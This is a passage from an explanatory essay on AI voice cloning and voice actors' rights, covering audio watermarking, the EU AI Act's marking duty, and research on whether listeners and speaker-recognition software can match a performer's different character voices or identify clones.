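Most researchers also neglect forgery. Serra and colleagues note that the usual tests cover attempts to remove a mark, but not attempts to change one or add one where it does not belong. A forged mark could make Tilley's genuine recording look synthetic, and a platform might then remove the recording or refuse to pay her. Fletcher writes that nobody can copy SynthID's mark onto audio that ElevenLabs did not generate, and that the mark survives trimming, speed changes and format conversion. He gives no figures for either claim.

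### What the law requires

The European Union has made marking compulsory, but not permission. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, though an amendment to the Act gave generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

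The law requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". Serra and colleagues found that no single method meets all four requirements, and recommended combining several. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* follows that approach. Signing the code is voluntary, but gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news media, the code calls for both signed metadata and a watermark, along with a free way for the public to check for them.

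A European Commission list of 18 November has 266 signatories, 103 of which signed the part about marking. They include Microsoft, OpenAI and the voice company Resemble AI. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) announced Google's decision to join but worried that overlapping labels would confuse people.

The European Commission has also written guidelines on what the duty covers. It approved the text in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, but postponed formal adoption until translations were ready. The limits of the exemption in Article 50(2) will matter to actors. It covers tools that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the material. Serra and colleagues treat noise reduction as exempt, but not a cloned voice speaking new sentences. A program that makes Tilley's real performance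 sound thirty years younger falls somewhere between the two.

ElevenLabs introduced its SynthID watermark in stages, starting with speech generated by free users. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* gives July 2026 as the planned date for the remaining products and subscribers. Audio the company generated before June does not carry the watermark. ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* explains that for these files the company's checking tool uses a classifier instead, which estimates from the sound whether ElevenLabs generated the audio. Because the classifier's answer is a statistical judgement, it deserves less trust than a detected watermark.

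Tilley may still have to try many detectors to trace one clip, because each finds only the marks it was built for. The code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors or to add a public signpost showing which one to use. However, Serra and colleagues point out that openly available watermarking systems are easier to attack, and suggest keeping the embedding software private while publishing the detector.

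### What a mark cannot reveal

A watermark identifies the generator, not the person whose voice it produced, so it works equally well for a star, a beginner and a voice that belongs to nobody. If the cartoon boy's new lines carried a watermark, Tilley could learn from it which company to contact, but not whether the voice is hers.

She can learn even less from the absence of a mark. A human may have made the recording, a generator may have produced it without a mark, or someone may have removed the mark. Serra and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers can add AudioSeal after generation without changing the generator. But anyone running such a generator on their own computer can skip that step. The people most determined to copy Tilley are the most likely to skip it, and European law will be hard to enforce against anonymous users of downloaded software.

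The permission requirement has a similar gap. A clone made with one actor's consent can sound like another actor, as Kato pointed out, and there may be no one to ask when a voice is designed from a text description. Supporters can fairly answer that accidental resemblance should be lawful, but they have more difficulty with deliberate imitation. Ford's agency could have paid Ula Hedwig for a clone of her Midler impression, recorded her consent and marked the voice as synthetic throughout the commercial. Midler would then have had no complaint under the rule.

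The marks would not have warned the audience either, since they are inaudible and viewers seldom run a detector on a commercial. A spoken or printed notice would prevent some of the confusion, but it would not restore Tilley's lost work. A producer who can buy a marked, licensed imitation of Tilley's boy voice has less reason to hire Tilley, even if every child watching knows the voice is synthetic.

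## Whether a performer's many voices are recognised as one person

All four rules depend at some point on a person or program connecting the cartoon boy with Joan Tilley. Researchers have tested whether software and listeners can recognise people who change their voices, and in two studies they used the same recordings for both.

### How one person produces many voices

*Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (Elbanna, 2023) describes the voice as a system with three parts. The lungs push air through the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx, making them vibrate at a speed that determines the pitch. The throat and mouth, which form the vocal tract, strengthen some frequencies and weaken others. The strengthened frequencies, called formants, distinguish one vowel from another and also make a speaker sound large or small.

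The vocal tract acts roughly like a plain tube closed at one end, because it is nearly closed at the vocal folds. The resonances of such a tube lie at (2*n* − 1)*c*/4*L*, where *n* is 1, 2, 3 and so on, *c* is the speed of sound and *L* is the length. A tube 15 cm long, roughly the length of a woman's vocal tract, has its first three resonances near 580, 1,750 and 2,920 hertz. If Tilley shortens the tube to 13.5 cm by raising her larynx and drawing back her lips, every resonance rises by 11% and she sounds like a smaller person. Her anatomy limits how much she can shorten it. She can also make her voice breathy, creaky or hoarse by changing how her vocal folds meet, and she can change the speed and rhythm of her speech.

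*Flexible voices* (Lavan, Burton and colleagues, 2018) reviews how these features change when people do something other than talk normally. In a whisper the vocal folds vibrate little or not at all, so most or all of the pitch disappears while the resonances remain. People who raise their voices over noise or distance also raise their pitch and lengthen their vowels. A singer takes her pitch and rhythm from the tune, adds vibrato and shifts her resonances. With age, pitch typically falls in women and rises in men, speech slows down, and the vocal folds change.

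Pronunciation can change too. Yang and colleagues cite Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts, in which her vowels moved towards a more mainstream accent between the 1950s and the early 1970s.

An actor may use nearly all of these changes at once. Nancy Cartwright, born in 1957, has voiced the ten-year-old Bart Simpson since the late 1980s. *Acoustical features related to representations of age and gender* (Hayashi and Morise, 2026), a study from Japan, examined women playing a small girl, a teenage girl, an adult woman, an old woman and a boy. Listeners formed a different impression of each character. The voices of the four female characters were related to how real voices change with age, but the boy's seemed to depend on a separate style. If the same is true of Tilley, her old woman draws on how old women really sound, while her boy may owe more to a convention her colleagues also use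 for playing boys.

Some features of a voice are harder to change than others. Yang and colleagues adopt the phonetician Francis Nolan's account, in which a voice results from the "constraints" of a speaker's vocal tract and the "choices" she makes within them. The thickness of the vocal folds and the shape of the palate are constraints. Habits of pronunciation also tend to persist, though actors train themselves to drop them. But none of these features has a fixed effect on the sound. The same palate, for example, affects the sound differently for every position of the tongue.

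It is therefore an empirical question whether enough of Tilley's voice remains in the boy's. The evidence from ordinary speakers is fairly encouraging. Lavan and colleagues describe a study that measured pitch, resonances and other features in everyday speech, including talk to pets. Each speaker's voice varied a great deal, but not more than the speakers' voices differed from one another.

### What the software connects

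The most direct test on actors is by Yamamoto and colleagues, whose results Kato summarises. Ten female voice actors each played five characters, and the researchers compared the recordings using the network design ECAPA-TDNN. Its equal error rate was 0.81% on celebrity interviews. On pairs of the actors' recordings, it was 2.60% when the styles matched and 25.10% when they differed. The actors spoke the same text throughout, so differences in wording cannot explain the gap.

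Guessing would produce an error rate of 50%, so the software does detect some of the actor's identity in her other characters. But a platform could not use the threshold at which both error rates are 25.10%, because the software would wrongly match a quarter of other people's clips. If the scores for same-speaker pairs and different-speaker pairs follow bell curves of equal width, an equal error rate of 25.10% puts the centres of the curves 1.34 standard deviations apart. At a threshold with a false-match rate of 0.5%, the software would then recognise the actor in only about 11% of comparisons between styles. For an equal error rate of 2.60%, the same calculation gives a distance of 3.89 standard deviations and a success rate of about 90%. Real scores seldom fit bell curves this well, but the difference between 11% and 90% is large enough that it would remain even if both estimates were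 fairly inaccurate.

A voice signature therefore depends heavily on whether the developer has a recording of the particular voice. If the developer enrols Tilley's boy voice separately, the software can compare recordings in the same style instead of across styles. But the 2.60% figure may overstate the software's accuracy, because a group of ten actors may not include anyone whose boy voice sounds much like Tilley's.

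*Speech After Gender* shows how the connection between a voice and its speaker weakens as the voice moves further from where it started. Three teachers who train transgender people to change their voices spoke with pitch, resonance and vocal weight each set to low, medium or high. Weight is roughly how heavy or buzzy a voice sounds, and it depends on how much of the vocal folds vibrates. Two of the teachers produced all 27 combinations, and the third produced 25.

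The researchers counted the steps between any two voices, from 0 for the same settings to 6 for opposite extremes. As the number of steps grew, the software's accuracy on pairs from the same speaker fell towards zero. The two systems' error rates of more than 20% are averages over small changes, where the software often recognised the speaker, and extreme changes, where it almost never did. The study had only three speakers, so the averages may not hold for other people, but accuracy declined in both systems.

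Untrained speakers can also confuse the software. *Variable frame rate-based data augmentation to handle speaking-style variability* (Afshan, Guo and colleagues, 2020) tested an older system on 100 speakers, using 30 seconds of speech at a time. When the system compared a person's enrolled conversation with more conversation, the equal error rate was 0.57%. The rate was 3.03% when the comparison was with reading aloud and 22.12% when it was with talking to pets. Pet talk has an exaggerated melody and is about as close as most people come to a cartoon voice. The test included only 16 recordings of it, so 22.12% is a rough figure.

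The researchers also adjusted the system with recordings of other people speaking in all four styles they studied, and the 22.12% fell to 12.50%. A developer could probably do something similar for actors, but would need recordings of many actors in many characters, and permission to use them.

Whispering seems to impair recognition less than acting does. In *InterBias-SV*, a whisper in one of the two recordings added only about six percentage points to the average equal error rate. A plausible explanation is that whispering leaves the vocal tract largely unchanged, whereas an actor playing a child changes the tract's shape as well as her pitch, but the two experiments used different recordings and systems, so comparing them can't confirm this. Yang and colleagues cite experiments on ageing in which ECAPA-TDNN's scores varied systematically with the number of years between two recordings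 of the same person, and the effect differed between languages and between men and women. None of these tests included singing.

### Listeners and software on the same recordings

Supporters of the recognition test might hope that people can recognise a speaker through a change of voice when software cannot. In *Speaker discrimination in humans and machines*, Afshan, Kreiman and Alwan (2020) played 30 listeners pairs of three-second clips from 40 American women the listeners did not know. After each pair, listeners decided whether they had heard one woman or two, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5. The researchers made the rating positive for "same" and negative for "different", giving each answer a score between −5 and 5. They could then calculate an equal error rate for people in the same way as for software.

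The table gives Afshan and colleagues' results for the 24 listeners whose native language was English. The last row, which they quote for comparison, comes from an earlier study of the same group of speakers.

| Clips compared | Listeners' equal error rate | Software's equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reading with reading | 6.96% | 14.35% |
| Conversation with conversation | 15.12% | 19.87% |
| Reading with conversation | 20.68% | 21.78% |
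| Reading with talking to a pet | 39.23% | 44.17% |

People did much better than software when both clips were in the same style, but that advantage disappeared when one clip was of reading and the other of conversation. With pet talk, neither did much better than guessing. The earlier study used an older system, so the software's 44.17% is not quite comparable with the figures above. The short clips probably also explain why the software did so much worse here than in the test with 30 seconds of speech. Cartoon lines are often short too, lasting about three seconds.

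Listeners and software made different mistakes. When Afshan and colleagues combined the scores from both, the error rate for comparing read speech with conversation fell to 16.39%, lower than either achieved alone. Anyone deciding a disputed case would therefore do better to use both than to rely on one alone.

Software scored higher than listeners on the voice teachers' recordings, but the difference in scores overstates its lead. In *Speech After Gender*, six people recruited online judged 200 pairs of recordings, half of which came from the same speaker, and were right 59% of the time. The teachers, each judging the other two, were right 63% of the time. The two systems scored about 78%, but they were tested on all possible pairs, only about a third of which came from the same speaker. A program that always answered "different" would have been right about 67% of the time on those pairs.

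The pattern of human errors is more informative than the averages. People recruited online consistently attributed clips to different speakers once the voices were more than three steps apart. Even the teachers, who change voices for a living and know how much a voice can vary, did no better than chance when the same person had produced the two most distant voices.

### Listeners who know the speaker

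Most of these listeners had never heard the speakers before, but the recognition test concerns people who have. Psychologists compare familiar and unfamiliar listeners with a sorting task. The listener drags icons representing the recordings into groups, one for each person she thinks she hears, without being told how many people there are. If she splits one person's clips into several groups, she has failed to recognise that person across changes of voice, while grouping two people together means she has failed to tell them apart.

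*The Curious Case of Impersonators and Singers* (Stevenage, Singh and Dixey, 2023) summarises two such experiments that used clips from American television dramas. Each set contained 30 clips of two actors. The expressive clips from *Breaking Bad* included shouting and strained speech. The table gives the most common answer in each group, with the range in brackets.

| Clips | Real number of people | Heard by listeners new to the programme | Heard by its viewers |
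|---|---|---|---|
| *Orange Is the New Black* | 2 | about 7 (2–17) | 2 (2–12) |
| *Breaking Bad*, calm speech | 2 | 6 (3–16) | 3 (2–9) |
| *Breaking Bad*, expressive speech | 2 | 9 (4–15) | 2 (2–9) |

Lavan and colleagues' review gives narrower figures for the first experiment, in which listeners who did not know the actors heard four to nine people and viewers heard three or four. By either set of figures, the listeners who did not know the actors heard several people when there were only two. They rarely confused the two actors with each other in ordinary speech, but they often mistook one actor for several people. The viewers did far better, though some of them also heard many more than two people. Both groups confused the two actors more often when the speech was expressive.

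Viewers still rely on the sound of the clips. In *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information*, Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues (2021) measured how similar the *Breaking Bad* clips were in their energy at each frequency. Both viewers and newcomers were more likely to attribute two clips to one person when the clips were acoustically similar. The two groups used this similarity in much the same way when the clips came in pairs. They differed only in the sorting task, where listeners could replay and compare clips freely.

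In *Talker and accent familiarity yield advantages for voice identity perception*, Njie, Lavan and McGettigan (2022) tested whether knowing a speaker or an accent helps listeners sort voice clips by speaker. They used clips of two actresses from *Derry Girls*, a comedy set in Northern Ireland. They divided the 126 listeners into four groups according to whether each had watched the show and whether each came from Northern Ireland or from the east or south-east of England. Both kinds of knowledge made the sorting more accurate, but knowing the actresses helped more, and more consistently.

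People who know a speaker personally can do better. Stevenage, Symons and colleagues (2019), in *Sorting through the impact of familiarity when processing vocal identity*, recorded three psychology lecturers reading a children's story, cut it into 52 clips and asked listeners to group the clips by speaker. The lecturers' students and colleagues sorted them into 3.2 people on average and misplaced one clip. Strangers sorted them into 6.9 people and misplaced ten. Eleven of the 20 listeners who knew the lecturers sorted every clip correctly, and no stranger did. All the listeners had just rated the names and faces of university staff, including these three, so those who knew the lecturers had a hint about whose voices they were hearing. A casting director who gives evidence for Tilley would have a similar hint, because she would know whose voice was in dispute.

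These results support the idea that directors and fellow actors make better witnesses than the public. But the lecturers all read the same story in the same manner, and each television actor played one character. The experiments show that people can learn how much a voice varies, but they don't show that people can recognise an actor from one role to the next.

This seems to be much harder. Lavan and colleagues describe a study in which listeners performed close to chance when identifying people they knew from falsetto speech, even when they heard 15 seconds of it. In another study, students recognised their own lecturers from laughter and strings of vowels better than strangers did, but still made many mistakes. Whispering also reduced accuracy, though never to chance. When speakers disguised themselves by sounding hoarse, nasal or extremely slow, strangers found it harder to match the disguised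 voice to the normal one. Tilley relies heavily on hoarseness and slowness to play the old woman.

Psychologists disagree about what a listener learns when she gets to know a voice. One theory is that she builds a mental model of the speaker's vocal tract and how it moves. She could then recognise the speaker from an unfamiliar sound, so a devoted fan might recognise Tilley in a character she had never heard. Another theory is that she stores examples and compares each new sound with the nearest one, in which case the fan would recognise only voices close to those she already knew. The falsetto result fits the second theory better. Lavan and colleagues also consider a mixture of the two, in which listeners form a separate model for each way of using the voice, such as speech, laughter and falsetto.

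### Singers and impersonators

Tilley's album raises the same problem, since people who know her audiobooks may not recognise her singing. Stevenage and colleagues gave 40 students 12 clips of singing and 15 of speech, and asked them to match each singer to the right speaking voice. The students did this once with British pop stars and once with singers they did not know. The stars sang cover versions, so the students could not identify them by the song.

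Singing made the task far harder, though knowing the singer helped a great deal. The students did better than chance with both groups of singers, but only narrowly with strangers, and there was one stranger whose two voices no student paired. An earlier study described by Stevenage and colleagues asked people whether a spoken clip and a sung one came from the same stranger. They were right 61.5% of the time when the clips contained words and 54.5% when they contained only vowels, compared with 50% for guessing.

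When both clips were speech, the students unexpectedly made more mistakes with the familiar stars than with the strangers. Stevenage and colleagues cautiously suggest that people who know how much a voice can vary become more willing to accept someone else's voice as another version of it. The strangers' two clips were probably also more alike, which would have made them easier to pair.

The same researchers studied the opposite problem, in which two people sound alike. They collected clips of 12 target celebrities, of professional impersonators imitating them, and of other celebrities of the same sex and similar age and accent. The 54 students tested knew all 12 targets. They could tell impersonator from target more often than chance would predict, but some imitations fooled most of them. When students heard both voices, they usually judged two of the 12 impersonators to be the same person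 as the target. When they heard one clip and were given a name, they usually accepted four impersonators as the real celebrity. When they heard both voices and had to pick out the celebrity, they usually chose the impersonator in only one case.

Listeners were easier to fool when they had nothing to compare with the imitation, and people usually hear a commercial or a cloned song that way. Listeners may also be fooled by what an impersonator talks about, since the clips covered the celebrity's usual subjects.

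Stevenage and colleagues then measured pitch, hoarseness and several other features. By their overall measure, the impersonator was closer to the target than the other celebrity in only five of 12 cases. The other celebrities were significantly closer in pitch. Impersonators often exaggerated a feature instead of matching it. In an earlier experiment they cite, listeners rated imitations from memory as less like the target than imitations made straight after hearing the target. However, the imitations from memory conveyed the target's identity more convincingly.

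This is some of the best evidence that an audience may recognise a caricature that a voice signature would miss. However, the researchers measured simple features rather than embeddings, and they left out rhythm, pauses and emphasis. A modern speaker-recognition system might have found more resemblance.

### The VTuber's fans

Only one of these experiments tested fans on acted characters. Hayashi and colleagues, whose work Kato also summarises, recruited 798 regular viewers of one VTuber, an online entertainer who appears as an animated character. The viewers heard pairs of acted voices and judged whether each pair came from one person. Some pairs included the VTuber's voice, and others contained only unfamiliar voices.

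The researchers reported sensitivity, a measure that separates the ability to hear a difference from a general tendency to answer "same". Call the share of same-speaker pairs that listeners accept as the same the hit rate, *H*, and the share of different-speaker pairs they wrongly accept the false-alarm rate, *F*. Sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. A listener who accepts 84% of the same-speaker pairs and 50% of the others has a sensitivity of 1. Someone who accepts both kinds equally often scores 0, however often that is. A negative score means that she accepts the wrong pairs more often than the right ones.

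When neither voice was familiar, the fans' sensitivity was −0.71. For example, they would get this score by judging 36% of same-speaker pairs and 64% of different-speaker pairs to be from the same speaker. When one of the voices was the VTuber's, their sensitivity was 0.46, which is better than chance but weak.

The fans also tended to answer "same" when they heard the VTuber. A second measure, *C* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], describes this tendency. A negative value means a readiness to answer "same", and the fans' value was −0.38. Together the two measures imply that about 73% of fans correctly judged that the pair from one person came from one person, while 56% wrongly attributed two people's voices to one person.

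Software could tell these pairs apart without the same difficulty. Cosine similarities were about 0.47 for same-speaker pairs and 0.18 for different-speaker pairs, a difference large enough for Kato's systems to separate them comfortably. The researchers had matched these values between pairs with and without the VTuber, so the pairs with the VTuber were no easier for software.

The experiment has serious limits. It concerned one VTuber, and each viewer heard only one pair of each kind, so every sensitivity score depends on two pairs of recordings. The pair of strangers may have been misleading. The pairs also came in a fixed order, which the researchers acknowledge may have influenced what viewers expected. With so few pairs, the experiment cannot establish how fans would do with other actors, even though it had many viewers. Kato notes, however, that earlier laboratory work also found people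 worse at judging identity from acted voices.

The fans' readiness to accept a match still matters for a lawsuit, because it is consistent with the mistakes students made about pop stars. Knowing a performer makes listeners better at recognising her, but it may also make them quicker to think they have recognised her.

### Which listeners, and which of her voices

Kato concludes that a claim that listeners would identify a performer has no definite meaning unless it specifies which listeners. The experiments suggest that it should also specify which of her voices they have heard before. If someone cloned the voice of Tilley's cartoon boy, a regular listener to her audiobooks would probably not recognise her, because the listener knows her well, but only as a narrator, and would have to follow her across a drastic change of voice. A child who watches the cartoon would probably recognise the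 boy without ever having heard of Tilley. A director who has recorded her in all five voices has the best chance of connecting the clone with her by ear.

Lawyers can reply that courts already deal with this, because judges don't ask whether everybody would recognise a voice. The courts in the Waits and Beijing cases both specified which listeners mattered. A court can do the same for Tilley by choosing the cartoon's viewers or members of her profession, and then hear evidence about that group. The low scores of strangers in these experiments would be irrelevant, because strangers would be outside the group.

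The reply is a good one. The experiments mostly test whether listeners can hear that two different voices belong to one person, but an audience may know this without hearing it. A viewer who has read the cast list knows that Tilley plays the boy, even if he would never have guessed it from her narration. He then only needs to recognise the boy's voice, which means comparing voices within one style. A clone can easily pass that comparison. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of clones of more than 200 speakers, in which listeners judged the clone and the real person to be the same on about 80% of trials.

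On this view, the results for changes of style harm Tilley mainly where neither a credit nor a recording connects her with the voice. For instance, she may have played a minor character without a credit, or a user may clone her narration and tell the generator to produce a character she has never performed. Naming the audience does not help her in such cases, since even her closest colleagues might not recognise her.

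The choice of audience also affects how often listeners misidentify a voice. A court that asks people who know the boy character is asking the listeners most likely to recognise a clone of him. But they would usually hear the disputed clip on its own, as the students did when four of 12 impersonators passed for the real celebrity, and they may accept it as readily as the VTuber's fans did. If the voice on the clip belongs to a colleague of Tilley's who plays boys in the same way, many of these listeners may sincerely testify that it is Tilley's.

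## Whether a similarity match names the right performer

The colleague who plays boys like Tilley's also poses a problem for software. A platform that has enrolled both women, and perhaps a thousand other actors, must decide whose voice a clip most resembles. Kato's July 2026 study tests that decision on professional voices.

Kato collected demo recordings of 1,168 Japanese voice actors, nearly all from their agencies, and cut them into 56,568 segments. The segments total about 63 hours, or roughly 48 four-second segments per actor. A demo recording advertises an actor's range, so it may contain narration, dialogue and character voices. Kato gave all of an actor's segments the same label.

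This follows from Kato's view that protecting an actor means protecting all of those voices, even though one performer's five voices can differ acoustically almost as much as the voices of five people. A test limited to natural voices would probably produce fewer errors, but it would show only how well matching identifies performers by their natural voices.

For each segment, the software searched all the others for the most similar one, and Kato counted an error if that one came from a different actor. This test is lenient because the software can get a segment of Tilley's boy voice right by finding another segment of the same voice, without connecting it with her narrating voice.

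Kato compared eight encoders, the neural networks that turn recordings into embeddings. ECAPA-TDNN, a general encoder trained on celebrity interviews, matched 13.3% of segments to the wrong actor. A combination of general encoders mismatched 4.6%, and an encoder trained on Japanese voice actors mismatched 2.7%.

### Why a threshold cannot correct a wrong choice

Suppose a new clip of Tilley's boy scores 0.62 against a colleague and 0.60 against Tilley. At a threshold of 0.65, the software reports no match. At 0.61 it reports only the colleague, and at 0.55 it reports both women, with the colleague first. No threshold puts Tilley first, because changing the threshold does not change the order of the scores.

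Score normalisation does little better at picking the right actor. The half of the formula that adjusts for the clip makes the same adjustment for every candidate, so only the half that adjusts for each enrolled actor can change their order. For the combination of encoders, normalisation cut the equal error rate for top matches from 15.6% to 7.0%, but the rate of wrong choices fell only from 5.1% to 4.4%.

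Re-ranking can change the order more. It rescores the candidates with statistical models, such as those used in probabilistic scoring. Kato trained these models on some of the actors and tested them on 497 others. The table shows how often the software chose the wrong actor. In the last column, the correct actor's matching segment had to come from a different recording.

| Encoder | Before re-ranking | After re-ranking | After re-ranking, different recording |
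|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 11.3% | 9.0% | 25.8% |
| Combination of general encoders | 3.9% | 2.6% | 13.0% |
| Voice-actor encoder | 1.6% | 1.4% | 13.9% |

Two more elaborate neural methods did not reduce the errors further. The last column is the best guide to what a platform should expect because it compares different files, whereas segments cut from one file share a microphone and often a character. On that test, the voice-actor encoder no longer outperforms the combination. A different file may also contain a different kind of performance, so some of the extra errors could come from the actor's range rather than a change of microphone. Kato's figures do not separate the two causes.

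In all these tests the right actor was on the list and the software had to name somebody. Kato also ran a test closer to a platform's task, with one averaged embedding per actor and half the actors left off the list. The threshold let only 1% of the unlisted actors' clips match anyone. Without re-ranking, the software named the right actor in 11.7% of the listed actors' clips with ECAPA-TDNN, 28.3% with the combination and 47.4% with the voice-actor encoder. All the clips were real recordings.

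### Wide ranges or similar voices

The errors could arise because voice actors sound alike or because each actor's voice varies so much. To find out, Kato compared the actors with professional speakers who had read sentences in a neutral voice. The equal error rate for top matches was about 23 times as high for the actors. When Kato replaced some of the readers' neutral clips so that each reader had eight ordinary clips, two in falsetto and two whispered, the ratio fell to about 2.6.

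Range therefore seems to be the largest single cause, but the ratio overstates how dominant it is. If the actors' error rate were 23% and the neutral readers' 1%, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that the varied clips had raised the readers' rate to about 9%, leaving a gap of 14 percentage points. Some of that gap may exist because the actors' voices are similar to one another. Some may come from the polished sound that demo recordings share, or because falsetto and whispering change a voice less than an actor's characters do.

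The encoders may also miss some of what distinguishes one performer from another. *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used embeddings capture mainly timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. If Tilley and her colleague give their boys the same rasp but time their lines differently, the embeddings may not capture the difference. Kato's results show a limit of the encoders and scoring methods Kato tested, and a new encoder might do better.

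### Clones of enrolled actors

Kato next cloned the voices of 120 of the actors with each of two systems. Seed-VC converts a recording of one person into another person's voice, and Irodori-TTS reads text aloud in a voice copied from a short sample. The software compared every clone with about 1,100 enrolled actors, using the threshold at which its two error rates on real speech were equal.

| Result | ECAPA-TDNN | Voice-actor encoder |
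|---|---|---|
| Seed-VC clones that matched their target | 68.2% | 81.8% |
| Seed-VC clones whose best match was an innocent actor | 19.0% | 1.5% |
| Irodori-TTS clones that matched their target | 51.0% | 67.5% |
| Irodori-TTS clones whose best match was an innocent actor | 17.6% | 4.7% |

The second and fourth rows count only matches above the threshold. A clone can appear in two rows, because its target may pass the threshold while someone else scores higher.

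With ECAPA-TDNN, the software missed about a third of the Seed-VC clones and half of the others. An average of 3.7 wrong actors also scored above the threshold for each Seed-VC clone, compared with 0.2 with the voice-actor encoder. Kato made the clones partly from audio that the software had enrolled, which probably helped it recognise the targets.

The software's wrong matches tended to fall on the same people. When it matched several clones of one actor to the wrong people, 39% to 65% of them went to a single colleague, compared with the 20% to 32% expected by chance. The software also often confused two actors' real recordings in both directions. One of Tilley's colleagues could therefore face repeated accusations over clones of Tilley, and vice versa.

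The missed clones still carried their target's identity. When Kato compared the clones with one another, the nearest neighbour of at least 95% of them was another clone of the same actor. But as a group, clones lie in a slightly different part of the embedding space from real speech, so a threshold set on real speech works poorly for them. A platform might miss fewer clones if it enrolled a few clones of Tilley alongside her recordings, or corrected her stored embedding for the difference. Kato recommends such a correction but did not test one.

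### Clones of everyone else

Most of the voices on a platform belong to people who have never enrolled. To represent them, Kato cloned the voices of 65 freelance actors who were not enrolled, so any match was false. ECAPA-TDNN matched 54.4% of the Seed-VC clones and 46.4% of the Irodori-TTS clones to an enrolled actor. The voice-actor encoder matched 13.6% and 17.9%, respectively.

The freelancers' real recordings produced false matches about as often as cloned speech did, at 48.9% and 17.5%, so cloning did not cause the errors. A platform using either encoder at this setting would regularly accuse actors of imitating someone when they were speaking in their own voices.

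According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), the defence in Kenjiro Tsuda's case against TikTok described a clone of this kind, saying that the person who posted the videos had trained the AI on a friend's voice. *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use* reports that Tsuda's side relied on an analysis of the audio. As in David Greene's dispute with Google, a high similarity score cannot establish whose voice the AI was trained on. The name of the TikTok account is more useful evidence. Yamaguchi reports that it was "Nanami", also the name of one of Tsuda's best-known characters, and that the judge considered whether the user obviously intended to exploit the appeal of Tsuda's voice.

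*VoxWatch* (2023), a benchmark based on celebrity interviews, confirms that false matches at a fixed threshold become more common as the list grows. Friedman (2019), in *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size*, found that the share of correct first choices falls steadily as the logarithm of the list's length increases, while the equal error rate for pairs stays about the same. A company could therefore quote about the same equal error rate for 100 performers as for 10,000, even though its system would name the right performer less often with the longer list. In Kato's study, ECAPA-TDNN chose the wrong actor about 7% of the time with 100 actors and about 13% of the time with the full list.

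Kato generated 60 voices from 15 written descriptions without cloning anyone. ECAPA-TDNN still falsely matched ten of them to an enrolled actor, and the voice-actor encoder matched seven. These rates are rough because the sample was small and came from one generator. The ECAPA-TDNN matches typically scored higher than an average pair of real recordings by the same actor, so a reviewer who saw only the score would mistake a coincidental match for a copy.

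Kato had good reasons to think most of these matches were coincidences. The two encoders never flagged the same voice, and they agreed on the nearest actor for only two of the 60. If the generator had memorised an actor's voice, both encoders should have recognised it. The matches were also spread over many actors. A platform that required both encoders to agree would have cleared all 60 voices, but it would presumably have missed more clones.

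### The price of a stricter threshold

The next table converts Kato's percentages for Seed-VC clones at five thresholds into numbers per 1,000 clones. "Right" means the clone matched its target, and "wrong" means its best match was an innocent actor, with a score above the threshold.

| False-match rate on real speech | ECAPA-TDNN: right | ECAPA-TDNN: wrong | Voice-actor encoder: right | Voice-actor encoder: wrong |
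|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the miss rate | 682 | 190 | 818 | 15 |
| 10% | 350 | 54 | 761 | 4 |
| 5% | 268 | 21 | 697 | 3 |
| 2% | 188 | 7 | 625 | 1 |
| 1% | 142 | 3 | 571 | 0 |

With ECAPA-TDNN, moving from the first row to the last cuts wrongful matches from 19.0% to 0.3%, but correct ones fall from 68.2% to 14.2%. On average, the platform loses about three correct matches for each wrongful one it avoids. This ratio rises along the way, reaching about eleven to one in the final step from 2% to 1%.

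Tilley might think eleven is too many, but the colleague who keeps receiving her complaints might not. The table also understates the case for strictness because it leaves out false matches to people who are not on the list, and a platform has far more audio of them than of the people who are.

A single threshold also suits some performers much better than others. The best threshold for an individual actor on ECAPA-TDNN ranged from 0.60 to 0.75. With one common threshold, 63% of the actors had a miss rate above 20%, and 47% had a false-match rate above 20%. A developer could set a threshold for each performer, but would need enough recordings of each one to do it well.

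ECAPA-TDNN also made more errors with women's voices, choosing the wrong actor for 24.5% of women's segments and 6.3% of men's. The voice-actor encoder's rates were 2.1% and 2.9%, so women's voices are not inherently harder to tell apart. ECAPA-TDNN's gap persisted when Kato looked at narration and dialogue separately, but its size depends partly on how many women are on the list, and agencies had published a gender for only 458 of the actors. The error rate was also higher for less famous actors, at 17.1% against 12.9% for the rest.

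One partial remedy is to adjust each score using the other speakers on the list. In *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence*, this raised identification accuracy by three to four percentage points on lists of 75 and 150 speakers, but slightly reduced it on lists of ten. Accuracy depended more on who was on the list, ranging from 76.2% to 91.5% across different lists of 75 speakers before any adjustment.

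Storing several vectors for each performer, which looked promising for Tilley, made almost no difference in Kato's test. With eight vectors per actor, the voice-actor encoder still matched 67.5% of Irodori-TTS clones to their targets, and the nearest actor was the wrong one for 22.4% of clones, down from 22.6%. However, Kato took both the clone samples and the averaged embedding from the start of each actor's recordings, so the average may already have covered the voice that the clone copied. Separate vectors should help more when someone clones a voice far from the average, as the cartoon boy's voice is from Tilley's narration.

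### A better encoder

Supporters of voice signatures can reply that Kato's worst figures come from an encoder trained on celebrity interviews, which is the wrong tool for protecting Japanese voice actors. The voice-actor encoder did better at every threshold. At the strictest one, it matched 57.1% of the Seed-VC clones to their targets and none to the wrong performer. For Irodori-TTS clones, it matched 34.7% correctly and 0.4% to the wrong performer. A performer who now searches for imitations by hand would be glad to have a tool that found a third or more of them and rarely named the wrong person.

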